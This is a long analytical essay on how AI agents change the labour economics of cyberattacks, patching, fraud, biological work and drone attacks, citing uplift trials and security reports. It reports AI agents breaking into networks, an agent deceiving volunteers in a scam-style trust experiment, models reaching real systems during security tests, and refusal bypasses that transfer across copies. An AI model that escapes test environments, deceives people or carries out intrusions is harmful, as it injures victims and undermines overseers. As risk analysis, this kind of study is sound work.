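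It is harder to tell whether 192 hours is the right target. Ten people working for four months put in about 6,400 hours. If their work divides neatly among many agents, a one-month task length may be enough. If a single agent had to keep track of all of it, the task length would have to double five more times, which would move the date to late 2029. In April 2026, British testers could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, CyberScoop reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy have since resolved part of that question, but not for a network with active defenders.

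The order in which states and criminals will adopt such agents seems less certain than the date. None of the reported attacks meets the institute's definition, but criminals began using simpler agents at least as early as states did. Anthropic reported the extortion of 17 organizations three months before it reported the Chinese espionage campaign, and one hacker appears to have run the Cairn attacks. States hide their operations better, so the public record probably understates what they do. Still, if a much simpler system can break into online shops, criminals don't have to wait for one that can stay hidden in a ministry for months.

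### Whether the middle or the bottom gains most

CSIS argues that groups with mid-level skills gain the most from AI, because they know enough to check what a model produces but used to lack the people to work quickly and on a large scale. It cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that gives North Korea and Akira, a group with more than 250 victims, as examples of such groups. Elite state hackers gain less because they could already do most of what AI offers, and beginners often can't recognize the model's mistakes. Two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, contain the same encryption flaws because both came from templates generated by the same criminal chatbot. In the Mexican case, one capable person directed every stage of the attack.

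A hacking competition gives some support to this view. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. But the teams probably chose whether to use agents, which would make the comparison weaker than a randomized trial. The competition also predates the strongest current models.

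Sperisen and colleagues argue, based on RAND's tests with Claude Code, that novices now benefit too. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google gave a similar warning in September 2026.

The disagreement is mainly about whether someone has to check the agent's work. A successful break-in needs little checking, so a beginner doesn't have to understand the exploit. But faulty encryption in ransomware may go unnoticed until a victim recovers the files without paying, or pays and can't recover them. CSIS's argument therefore applies better to the later stages of an attack than to the break-in. The essay's description of autonomous attacks as "largely aspirational" was reasonable in the spring of 2026, but Cairn and exploit_agent have since made it outdated.

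The two sides also define gains differently. A beginner who goes from no break-ins to 20 has gained more in ability than a group that goes from 50 to 500, but the group adds 450 break-ins and already knows how to collect a ransom. For the next year or so, mid-level criminals will therefore probably cause more of the added losses. Beginners will add many break-ins that earn them little, although the victims will still have to clean up.

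### Whether needing accomplices restrains attackers

A large team is a risk to its own leader, because members can leak, quarrel, refuse orders or get arrested. If agents replace most of the team, these risks shrink. The argument is familiar from politics, where rulers need soldiers and officials who obey. For computer crime, Florêncio and Herley come closest to making it, arguing that a shortage of money mules limits bank fraud and that criminals can't enforce contracts and often cheat one another. Just Security makes the related point that operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators were in charge and could pause or abort them.

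A simple formula shows how team size could matter. If each member has a chance q of exposing the group in a given year, independently of the others, the group stays hidden with probability

(1 − q)^n

If q, the chance that any one person exposes the operation, is 1 percent, a team of ten stays hidden 90 percent of the time and a team of 81, the number on Conti's leaked payroll, 44 percent of the time. A team of 1,000 would almost certainly be exposed. Yet intelligence agencies employ thousands of people and keep operating for decades, so their members are probably far more reliable than this, and the agencies can probably survive exposure. American spying, for example, continued after the release of documents that revealed 231 American operations in 2011.

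Criminal groups suffer from their members' weaknesses. The ransomware groups Conti and Black Basta both had their internal chats leaked. In January 2020, negotiators at Coveware lost contact for several weeks with an extortion group, probably based in China, which later explained that a virus had sickened its whole team. Coveware now thinks the virus may have been COVID-19. LockBit fell from first place among ransomware groups to 35th after sustained police pressure, according to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*.

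But the crime continued without them. Another group, Qilin, took first place and listed more than 40 victims in almost every month of 2025, while the number of claimed attacks rose by half. Criminals also cooperate better than the argument assumes. *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, in Harvard Magazine, describes how separate groups hijack websites, send phishing emails and hire mules. Moore found that the attackers worked together much better than the companies trying to stop them. The need for accomplices has made individual groups fragile and expensive to run, but there is little sign that it has kept down the total number of profitable attacks, with mules as the main exception.

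Many attackers already work alone. "Lone Wolf" was the largest category of attacker in Coveware's cases from the second quarter of 2026, at 17 percent, though Coveware doesn't say how many of them used AI. A lone attacker has no accomplices who could betray him, but his arrest or illness can stop the whole operation.

Refusal may matter more for attacks that most criminals would find abhorrent. Conti's recruiters sometimes hid the purpose of the work from programmers, which suggests they expected some to refuse. Someone who will help steal from a company may not help shut down a hospital, though nobody has measured how often such reluctance prevents an attack. Agents can also refuse. But an attacker has to persuade each human recruit separately, while a method that gets around one agent's refusal will probably work on every other copy of that agent.

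Attackers who use agents can also be caught in new ways. An AI company can report its customers, as Anthropic did. Even an attacker who uses only open-weight models has to protect the agents' records, which the Cairn hacker failed to do.

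## Whether defenders' labor scales as well

Agents that are cheap for attackers are also cheap for defenders. A company can run the same models against its own network, with permission and help from its staff. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports AISI's estimate that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost $168, about half the $310 calculated above from another model's prices. At $168 per test, testing a similar network every month would cost about $2,000 a year. If defenders buy enough of this labor, attempted attacks could increase without causing more break-ins.

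However, an attacker's agent has done its job once it finds a way in, while a defender still has to close it.

### One flaw, from discovery to installed fix

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in a widely used open-source program. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and tell the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write and release a fix. Every organization that uses the program then has to notice the update, check that it doesn't break anything and install it.

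| Step | What agents speed up | What still waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Confirming it | Building a working demonstration | Judging how serious it is |
| Writing the fix | The first draft | The maintainers' review |
| Deciding what is urgent | Sorting alerts, matching updates to systems | Setting priorities |
| Testing and approval | Some of the tests | Accepting responsibility for an outage |
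| Installation | Routine updates | Scheduling downtime, replacing old equipment |

Finding flaws has sped up most. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected partners use its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own code by June. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026) cites Google's count of newly disclosed flaws across the industry, which rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July. Microsoft alone fixed 1,413 in October, more than it had ever fixed in a whole year.

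People have not confirmed flaws as fast as AI models find them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in open-source projects, but people had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check the rest.

By November 2, the total had reached 37,966. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's records listed only 217 of these, or 0.6 percent, as fixed. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked that criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that maintainers had released fixes for 629. Anthropic had told them about only 5,087 of the flaws, so a fairer figure for the maintainers is 12 percent. Neither count includes flaws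 that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may have encouraged its harsher reading.

Many reports also matter less than the model's output indicates. Outside security firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they checked to be valid, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Of 34 published reports about curl, a program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

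Cornelißen's own project is much smaller, but it checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80 percent of them. These figures are self-reported, which makes them weak evidence, but they fit Anthropic's view that checking flaws now takes longer than finding them.

*Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes how Anthropic has started to send maintainers proposed fixes along with its reports, which saves them some work. But at the projects' request, Anthropic also sent almost 5,000 reports that nobody had reviewed, which maintainers must check themselves. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* notes that backlogs have forced some bug bounty programs to close.

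### Days to exploit, months to install

Attackers can move quickly once a flaw becomes public. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026. Exploitation started three days after disclosure on average, and within a week in 71 percent of cases (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that, of 332 exploited flaws, attackers used 36 percent within a day of publication and another 27 percent within the week.

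The US government's catalog of exploited flaws shows much longer delays. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, calculated a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation, with 47 percent of flaws taking more than a year. Confirmation can come long after the first attack, and the catalog covers many years, while Rapid7 counted only one recent quarter. Still, Heaton's figures show that attackers keep exploiting old flaws, as Allodi and colleagues also found.

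Organizations install fixes much more slowly than attackers exploit new flaws. Moody's, the credit rating company, found that organizations took a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days to fix others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data come from February 2026, before the surge in flaws discovered by AI. At 1,293 firms, 86 to 97 percent of open serious flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These percentages exaggerate the typical delay, because flaws that firms fix quickly drop out of the count.

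If half of all systems receive a fix within m days and the rest follow at a steady rate, the share still vulnerable after t days is

2^(−t/m)

With a median installation time of 87 days, 98 percent of systems are still vulnerable on day three, when attacks typically begin. If the median were 12 hours, fewer than 2 percent would still be vulnerable. Having agents write the fix sooner doesn't shorten the wait for installation, and it can make attacks start sooner, because a system like exploit_agent finds the flaw by studying the fix.

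Verizon's yearly study of data breaches suggests that organizations' ability to install fixes has hardly grown. According to Information Security Buzz, organizations fully fixed 38 percent of the flaws in the US catalog in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025, while the number they faced rose by half. At those rates, an organization that fixed 38 of 100 such flaws in 2024 would have fixed 39 of 150 in 2025. The median time to fix such a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

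*66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026) summarizes a survey of 1,300 security leaders by the software security company Chainguard. At companies with over $1 billion in yearly revenue, 66 percent admitted leaving serious flaws open at least sometimes. They blamed disruption (48 percent) and competing business priorities (46 percent). Smaller companies most often mentioned the difficulty of testing updates (59 percent). These reasons have little to do with finding flaws or writing fixes. Agents can help with testing, but a factory manager, for example, still has to agree to stop the production line for an update.

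Some equipment gets no fixes because its maker no longer supports it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in May that organizations would have to replace such equipment or bring it back under support, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

### Why attackers may gain more

Many security plans rely on an assumption that Irregular describes as attacker scarcity. Even large companies plan for few serious attempts and a limited number of capable opponents, and they expect many attackers to give up for lack of expertise. Irregular argues that agents undermine these plans because attackers can pick the weakest point, whereas defense "must hold everywhere". More attempts also produce more alerts, and human analysts may be unable to keep up with them.

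The claim that defense must hold everywhere is too strong if a single weakness gives an attacker only part of the network. Irregular itself recommends limiting what each account and machine can reach, so that an intruder has to get past several defenses. It thinks AI can help most by keeping these limits in place as a company's systems change.

Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, argue instead that it is enough for agents to excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication, even if they aren't better hackers than people. The Cairn campaign supports this, since its agents made up for a low success rate by making many attempts. Adkins and colleagues also warn that defenders can no longer count on having time to install fixes, which is consistent with Rapid7's three-day average.

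But the same test applies to defenders' agents. Adkins and colleagues describe a 2025 US government contest in which seven teams' AI systems found 54 flaws in four hours of computing. An agent that excels in scale or speed is useful to both sides, so passing the test doesn't show which side gains more.

Fast attacks without human involvement predate AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) gives the example of WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to between 3 million and 16 million computers. But every copy used the same exploit, so one update protected a computer against all of them. Agents that try a different method when the first one fails are harder to stop this way.

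Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, gives a more convincing reason why attackers may gain more, which Martin (2026) summarizes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can tell that it has succeeded because the exploit works. Defenders often have no such signal, and they act on systems that people are using, where a bad firewall rule can stop a business just as an attack can. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

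Attackers can tolerate a much higher error rate than defenders can. Cairn's operator did well with a success rate of 8 percent. But if a company's agent makes 300 separate updates a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the company will have at least one outage in about 26 percent of months, or roughly three months a year. Few managers would let an agent continue unsupervised with that record, even though it made no serious mistake in 99.9 percent of its updates.

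Chismon recommends judging each kind of automation by how much it could affect, how predictable it is and how easily someone could reverse it. An agent that summarizes reports for an analyst passes this test easily, but one that changes a hospital's network does not, and Chismon says that making such actions safe is an unsolved problem. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC is nevertheless planning a Cyber Shield in which some agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against them, possibly without human intervention.

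### Why defenders may keep pace

Chismon's objection matters least before software is in use. A developer can test a proposed fix thousands of times to see whether the exploit still works, without disrupting any customer. Developers also have the source code and don't have to hide what they are doing. If they remove a flaw before release, customers don't have to install a fix for it.

The work of installing released fixes grows more slowly than the number of flaws. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's head as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Online services take even less work to patch, since the provider can install a fix once for all its customers.

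Adkins and colleagues describe two further steps, which they call speculative. Software companies could have agents find and repair flaws continuously before each release. Later, organizations could have their own agents patch products they bought, without waiting for the makers. The second step would help with neglected software, but it leaves open who is responsible if a customer's patch causes damage.

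Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders should build attacking agents themselves, because tools that only detect suspicious code don't predict how an attacker would use it. These agents would also help organizations with more open flaws than they can fix, because successful test attacks show which flaws an intruder could use.

They propose keeping these agents inside closed, audited cyber ranges and releasing them in stages according to measured skill. Records of the attacks could then train agents that only detect and repair flaws. The plan depends on ranges that agents can't escape, but in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. It would also speed up finding flaws and writing fixes more than approving and installing those fixes.

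A mathematical case for optimism comes from Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University, considered attackers who each try something different, unlike copies of a worm. If an attacker must get past n defenses and each fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

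Ten weak defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time keep the risk from five attempts to about 0.1 percent. Keeping the risk that low takes 16 defenses against 500 attempts and 27 against 5 million, so a millionfold increase in attempts requires less than three times as many defenses.

Lohn also considered attackers who learn. In this case, each defense takes an average of 20 attempts to break and then stays broken for that attacker. Defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each attempt, and when they do, they remove the attacker and repair everything. Lohn calculated that with 15 defenses, the chance that even one of 100,000 such attackers would break in is below 5 percent.

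That result is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts. Some will be lucky and break several defenses early, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones decide the outcome. If p is the chance that an attempt breaks a defense and u the chance that a failed attempt goes unnoticed, one attacker's chance of getting through is

(p / (1 − (1 − p) × u))^n

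With Lohn's numbers, this is about 1 in 22,000, so at least one of the 100,000 attackers would almost certainly succeed. The table uses this corrected formula and keeps p at 5 percent.

| Defenses | Chance of noticing a failed attempt | Break-in risk, 10 attackers | 1,000 attackers | 100,000 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5% | Under 0.01% | 0.04% | 4% |
| 15 | 5% | 0.04% | 4% | 99% |
| 15 | 1% | 53% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
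| 5 | 5% | 30% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after the correction. At a 5 percent chance of detection, each additional defense roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, so one more defense offsets a doubling in the number of attackers. Seven more defenses would restore the protection that Lohn expected from 15. But this works only if someone notices and removes intruders. Otherwise, an attacker who learns will eventually get through any number of defenses.

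The model also assumes that defenses fail independently, although a stolen administrator password may get an intruder past several at once. Lohn acknowledges that extra defenses cost money and slow people down at work.

Lohn also finds that if attackers and defenders speed up equally, a single attack is no more likely to succeed, although each attacker can make more attempts in the same time. The outcome of an attack depends most on how quickly defenders notice an intruder compared with how quickly the intruder gets past each defense. Defenders can change that ratio by slowing attackers down, for instance by locking accounts after failed logins or requiring approval for risky actions.

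So far, exploitation has not risen as fast as discovery. According to Google figures that Selden cites, attackers exploited an average of 10.5 flaws a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a 71 percent increase, while monthly disclosures doubled between January and July. Rapid7 found that AI played a practical part in only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked. Investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share may be higher.

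VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. The numbers don't show whether attackers had little use for the others or organizations fixed them in time. Verizon's researchers blame the recent rise in break-ins through software flaws more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

On this evidence, large software makers with access to the best models may well keep pace with attackers at finding flaws, but their customers are falling behind at installing the fixes.

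### Why small organizations are the hard case

Being overlooked used to protect a firm with 50 employees. Suppose it has five of the defenses in the corrected model and someone who notices 5 percent of failed attempts. One attacker would have a 3.5 percent chance of getting through. With the same defenses, the chance that at least one gets through would be 30 percent for ten attackers and 97 percent for 100.

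Agents lower the value a target must have for an attack to break even, by enough to make that increase in attention plausible. Moody's analysts also expect smaller and mid-sized companies to become more worthwhile to attack, but they think companies with large networks and poor patching face the greatest financial risk.

The firm could afford its own agents. But if a $168 test found 20 weaknesses and a consultant at $60 an hour took two hours to fix each, the repairs would cost $2,400, about 14 times as much as the test. The firm would also need someone who could decide which findings mattered and notice when an agent's repair had broken something. Large companies already employ such people, but for a small one, hiring a single security specialist may cost more than all its other defenses.

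Small firms do have some advantages. They usually have fewer systems and less custom software, so they can install updates automatically with less risk. They can also have a large provider host their email and files, with security staff who protect many customers at once. In Chainguard's survey, only 27 percent of security leaders at companies with less than $250 million in revenue admitted knowingly leaving serious flaws unfixed. These companies may patch better, or they may know less about their own flaws.

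However, providers can't protect everything. A shop may still run its own website with an old payment plug-in, and a workshop may depend on a machine whose software nobody has updated for ten years. Low-effort attacks are most likely to reach these systems.

### The NCSC's advice of December 1, 2026

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed AISI's Zero Energy results. The agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization.

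The NCSC expects openly available models to reach similar skill during 2027. It warns that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. A company that accepted a weakness because few people could exploit it would now have to reconsider that decision.

KBY Technologies summarizes the practical advice. Organizations should disconnect anything that doesn't need to be on the internet, put many of the remaining systems behind a secure login, and monitor them continuously for intruders. They should install fixes for exposed systems "within hours (rather than days)". If nobody can update or monitor an internet-facing system, its owner should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in. The agency also recommends passkeys (logins without a password), tested backups and practice in responding to an attack.

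Patching within hours is far faster than the median of 87 days. Even the US government was only considering a three-day deadline for federal agencies in the spring, down from an average of three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Most organizations could not soon meet the NCSC's target for all their systems, even with agents.

Disconnecting some systems from the internet makes it more realistic to patch the rest within hours. A company that disconnects 80 of its 100 exposed systems has only 20 to patch that quickly. A small firm can do this without hiring a security team, although it may lose conveniences such as remote access to an old machine. Tested backups also help if an attacker gets in before a system is patched, but they can't stop a thief from publishing stolen files.

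## Fraud, biological and physical attacks

Agents are well suited to computer intrusion because an attacker does nearly all the work through software. Fraud also requires winning a stranger's trust, biological attacks require handling living material, and physical attacks require moving objects. How much agents could increase each kind of attack depends on which labor was scarce, whether software can do it, and what would limit attacks next.

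### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Fraud is the closest match to intrusion because much of the work is typing. In the classic email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Sending a million such emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the people who reply. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley used that work to explain why so many scammers mention Nigeria when many people already associate it with scams. In one online catalog of scam emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named other West African countries.

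Herley argues that the absurd story saves the scammer time by putting off almost everyone except the most gullible, who are the most likely to pay. A believable email would attract many people who correspond for a while, become suspicious and never pay.

Suppose a share d of the people who reply would eventually pay. If the scammer gains G from each of them, after costs, and loses C on each person who backs out, answering everyone is profitable only if

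d > C / (G + C)

If 1 in 100 would pay, answering everyone is profitable only if G is more than 99 times C. As C approaches zero, it becomes profitable even if hardly anyone pays.

The table uses invented numbers to compare two emails. Each victim pays $2,000, and a conversation costs the attacker $20 if a person handles it or 50 cents if an agent does.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit with people | Profit with agents |
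|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 5 | $8,000 | $9,950 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 20 | −$160,000 | $35,000 |

In this example, a believable email earns more than a ridiculous one once a conversation costs less than about $3. Scammers with cheap agents would therefore have less reason to make their emails ridiculous. Scams would become harder to recognize, and cautious people would lose money more often.

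Cheap replies would also weaken a defense Herley recommends, wasting scammers' time with fake victims. Answering a hundred fake replies costs the scammer $2,000 if people do it and $50 if agents do.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. The emails that mention Nigeria may come from beginners who rarely make money. That is a good objection to his explanation of the wording, but cheaper conversations still make less promising victims worth pursuing.

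### Agents and the workers in scam compounds

Agents can also tailor the first message to each target. In a 2024 experiment with 101 participants, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54 percent of those who received phishing emails researched and written by AI clicked the link. Emails by human experts were clicked at the same rate, and generic ones at 12 percent. A click only starts a fraud, however, and the most labor-intensive scams take weeks of conversation.

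In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends or courts someone online and persuades them to put money into a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to talk to the targets. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that such groups were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

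For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff found victims and gained their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13 percent managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered money and persuaded victims to invest.

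If agents did all the work of that 87 percent, the remaining staff could in principle handle 7.7 times as many victims (1 / 0.13). This is an upper limit, because the number of people who can close deals would probably then limit the number of victims. Insiders said groups trust only their most skilled staff to close, since a mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

The researchers also tested whether an agent can gain someone's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scams. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18 percent (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more.

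The sample is small, and another ten volunteers dropped out. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. But the agent used models that are now long out of date, and to replace workers who follow a script, it only has to perform as well as they do.

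There is little evidence that this replacement has happened. All 34 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies, which is uplift rather than replacement. Some groups were testing AI-written greetings and letting one worker handle more conversations at once, but nobody reported an agent that did all the trust-building. The insiders said trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying for a model.

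That may no longer be true. A scam conversation that used 250,000 tokens a day for two months would cost about $13 at the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI paid in its tests of Claude Opus. Even if only 1 in 100 conversations succeeded, the computing would cost $1,300 per victim, while victims often lose tens of thousands of dollars. Safeguards may add little to the cost, since the three content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the scam conversations, which looked like ordinary friendly chats.

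Agents would also make these groups harder to stop. The police can raid a compound and free the workers, but a group that relies on agents doesn't need a compound. Fewer people might then suffer forced labor, but more might lose their savings. As with ransomware, a shortage of money mules would hardly limit these groups, because the victims send cryptocurrency themselves.

### Why advice does not replace laboratory practice

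In biology, the scarce labor includes hands-on work. Written instructions can leave out what researchers call tacit knowledge, which people learn from practice, such as how a step should look when it is going well. A bread recipe can say to knead the dough until it is smooth, but a beginner has to handle dough to learn what that means.

People have relied on uplift studies more in biology than in any other field, and the results depend heavily on whether the task is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and contrasts this with much weaker laboratory results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI multiplied non-experts' odds of writing a workable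 plan for a sensitive laboratory procedure by 4.7.

The largest laboratory trial found no such effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks that tested skills relevant to virus research. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the others had only the internet.

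In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent), and for almost every intermediate step, more of them reached it. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A very large uplift is therefore unlikely, at least for those models, but a moderate one is still plausible. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to carry out manual tasks.

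Poor advice also held the participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined one task in which people had to choose materials and a method on a computer before starting the laboratory work. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. If all 60 had used a workable combination and succeeded at the same 41 percent rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But the models' mistakes clearly mattered, and the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several of them.

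Researchers disagree about how long the remaining practical skills take to learn. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people often treat easy and difficult skills as a single barrier. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues note that basic skills are not rare, since US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022 alone.

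Inexperience is a weak safeguard, but in Hong and colleagues' trial, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks after eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. Basic techniques may be easy to learn one at a time but hard to combine without a teacher.

Newer models may also help with the difficult skills. AISI found that models were up to 90 percent better than experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. But AISI has published much less about those studies than Hong and colleagues did about theirs.

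Laboratory evidence on the newest models is scarce. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier studies, including two laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. The AI developer Reflection tested its new model in a small uplift trial, but participants only wrote plans. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the company's laboratory trials as early-stage. The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

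### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots could do some of the hands-on work that advice can't replace. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on practical biology tasks, including programming laboratory equipment, and found that the agents matched or exceeded experts. An uplift trial in which people do the lab work would not measure an agent's skill at programming robots.

Even when AI agents run experiments, people still do much of the other work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn a written request into an experiment and coordinate the machines that carry it out. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, interpreted some of the results and dealt with a few equipment failures. The demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. The person who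 requests an experiment may need little expertise, but only because other people have already supplied it.

Agents are also still poor at deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave them records from 20 real research projects, up to a point where the scientists had made a decision. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria for a good next step. They usually interpreted the earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but they struggled to choose what to test. Better models may fix that quickly, but someone will still have to restock the lab's supplies.

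Some companies run experiments for customers who never visit the laboratory. These customers do not need manual skill, but they depend on a company that can check who they are and what the work is for. As laboratories become more automated, those checks will have to prevent some of the misuse that the shortage of skilled people prevents now.

Automation would also have to become much more widespread before biological attacks could multiply the way intrusions have. An attacker can start a hundred copies of a hacking agent from one computer, but a hundred copies of a biology agent would still have to share the laboratory space and equipment the attacker can get.

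### How many drones one operator can direct

The number of available pilots has limited drone attacks. Someone usually steers a small attack drone by video until it hits its target, so each drone in the air occupies one person. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said the operation had used a corresponding number of operators.

Autonomy reduces the time that each drone needs from its operator. If a drone needs a minutes of attention and can then fly by itself for b minutes, one person can direct about

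(a + b) / a

drones in turn. Researchers who study how people work with robots call this number fan-out. A drone that needs constant steering has a fan-out of one. If it needs one minute of attention in every ten, one person can direct ten drones.

The formula assumes that the drones need attention at different times, but in an attack they may all need it at once. If 100 drones reach their targets within the same minute and a person takes 10 seconds to approve each strike, 17 people have to be ready. Drones that choose their own targets remove this limit. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore also limits the size of an attack, provided the person has time to make a real decision.

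Software does not replace the other people and supplies that an attack needs. Someone has to build or buy the drones, arm them, move them within range and launch them. The Ukrainian operation took more than 18 months to prepare. If an attack needs 100 pilots and 50 other people, replacing every pilot would let the same 150 people launch three times as many drones, but they would also need three times as many drones and explosives. An attack drone usually destroys itself, whereas an agent that fails to break into one network can try another for the price of the computing.

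The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker could launch large numbers of them without needing an operator for each one. A few people could do what once took an army. Bombs already let small crews kill many people, but autonomous weapons could also target particular people and leave buildings standing.

This argument is much stronger for governments than for small groups. At a hypothetical $500 each, a million drones would cost $500 million before explosives, storage and transport. Many governments could afford that, but few criminal or terrorist groups could, and the purchase would be hard to hide. A small group might still launch more drones than it has pilots, which could be enough for a deadly attack but would not give it the strength of an army.

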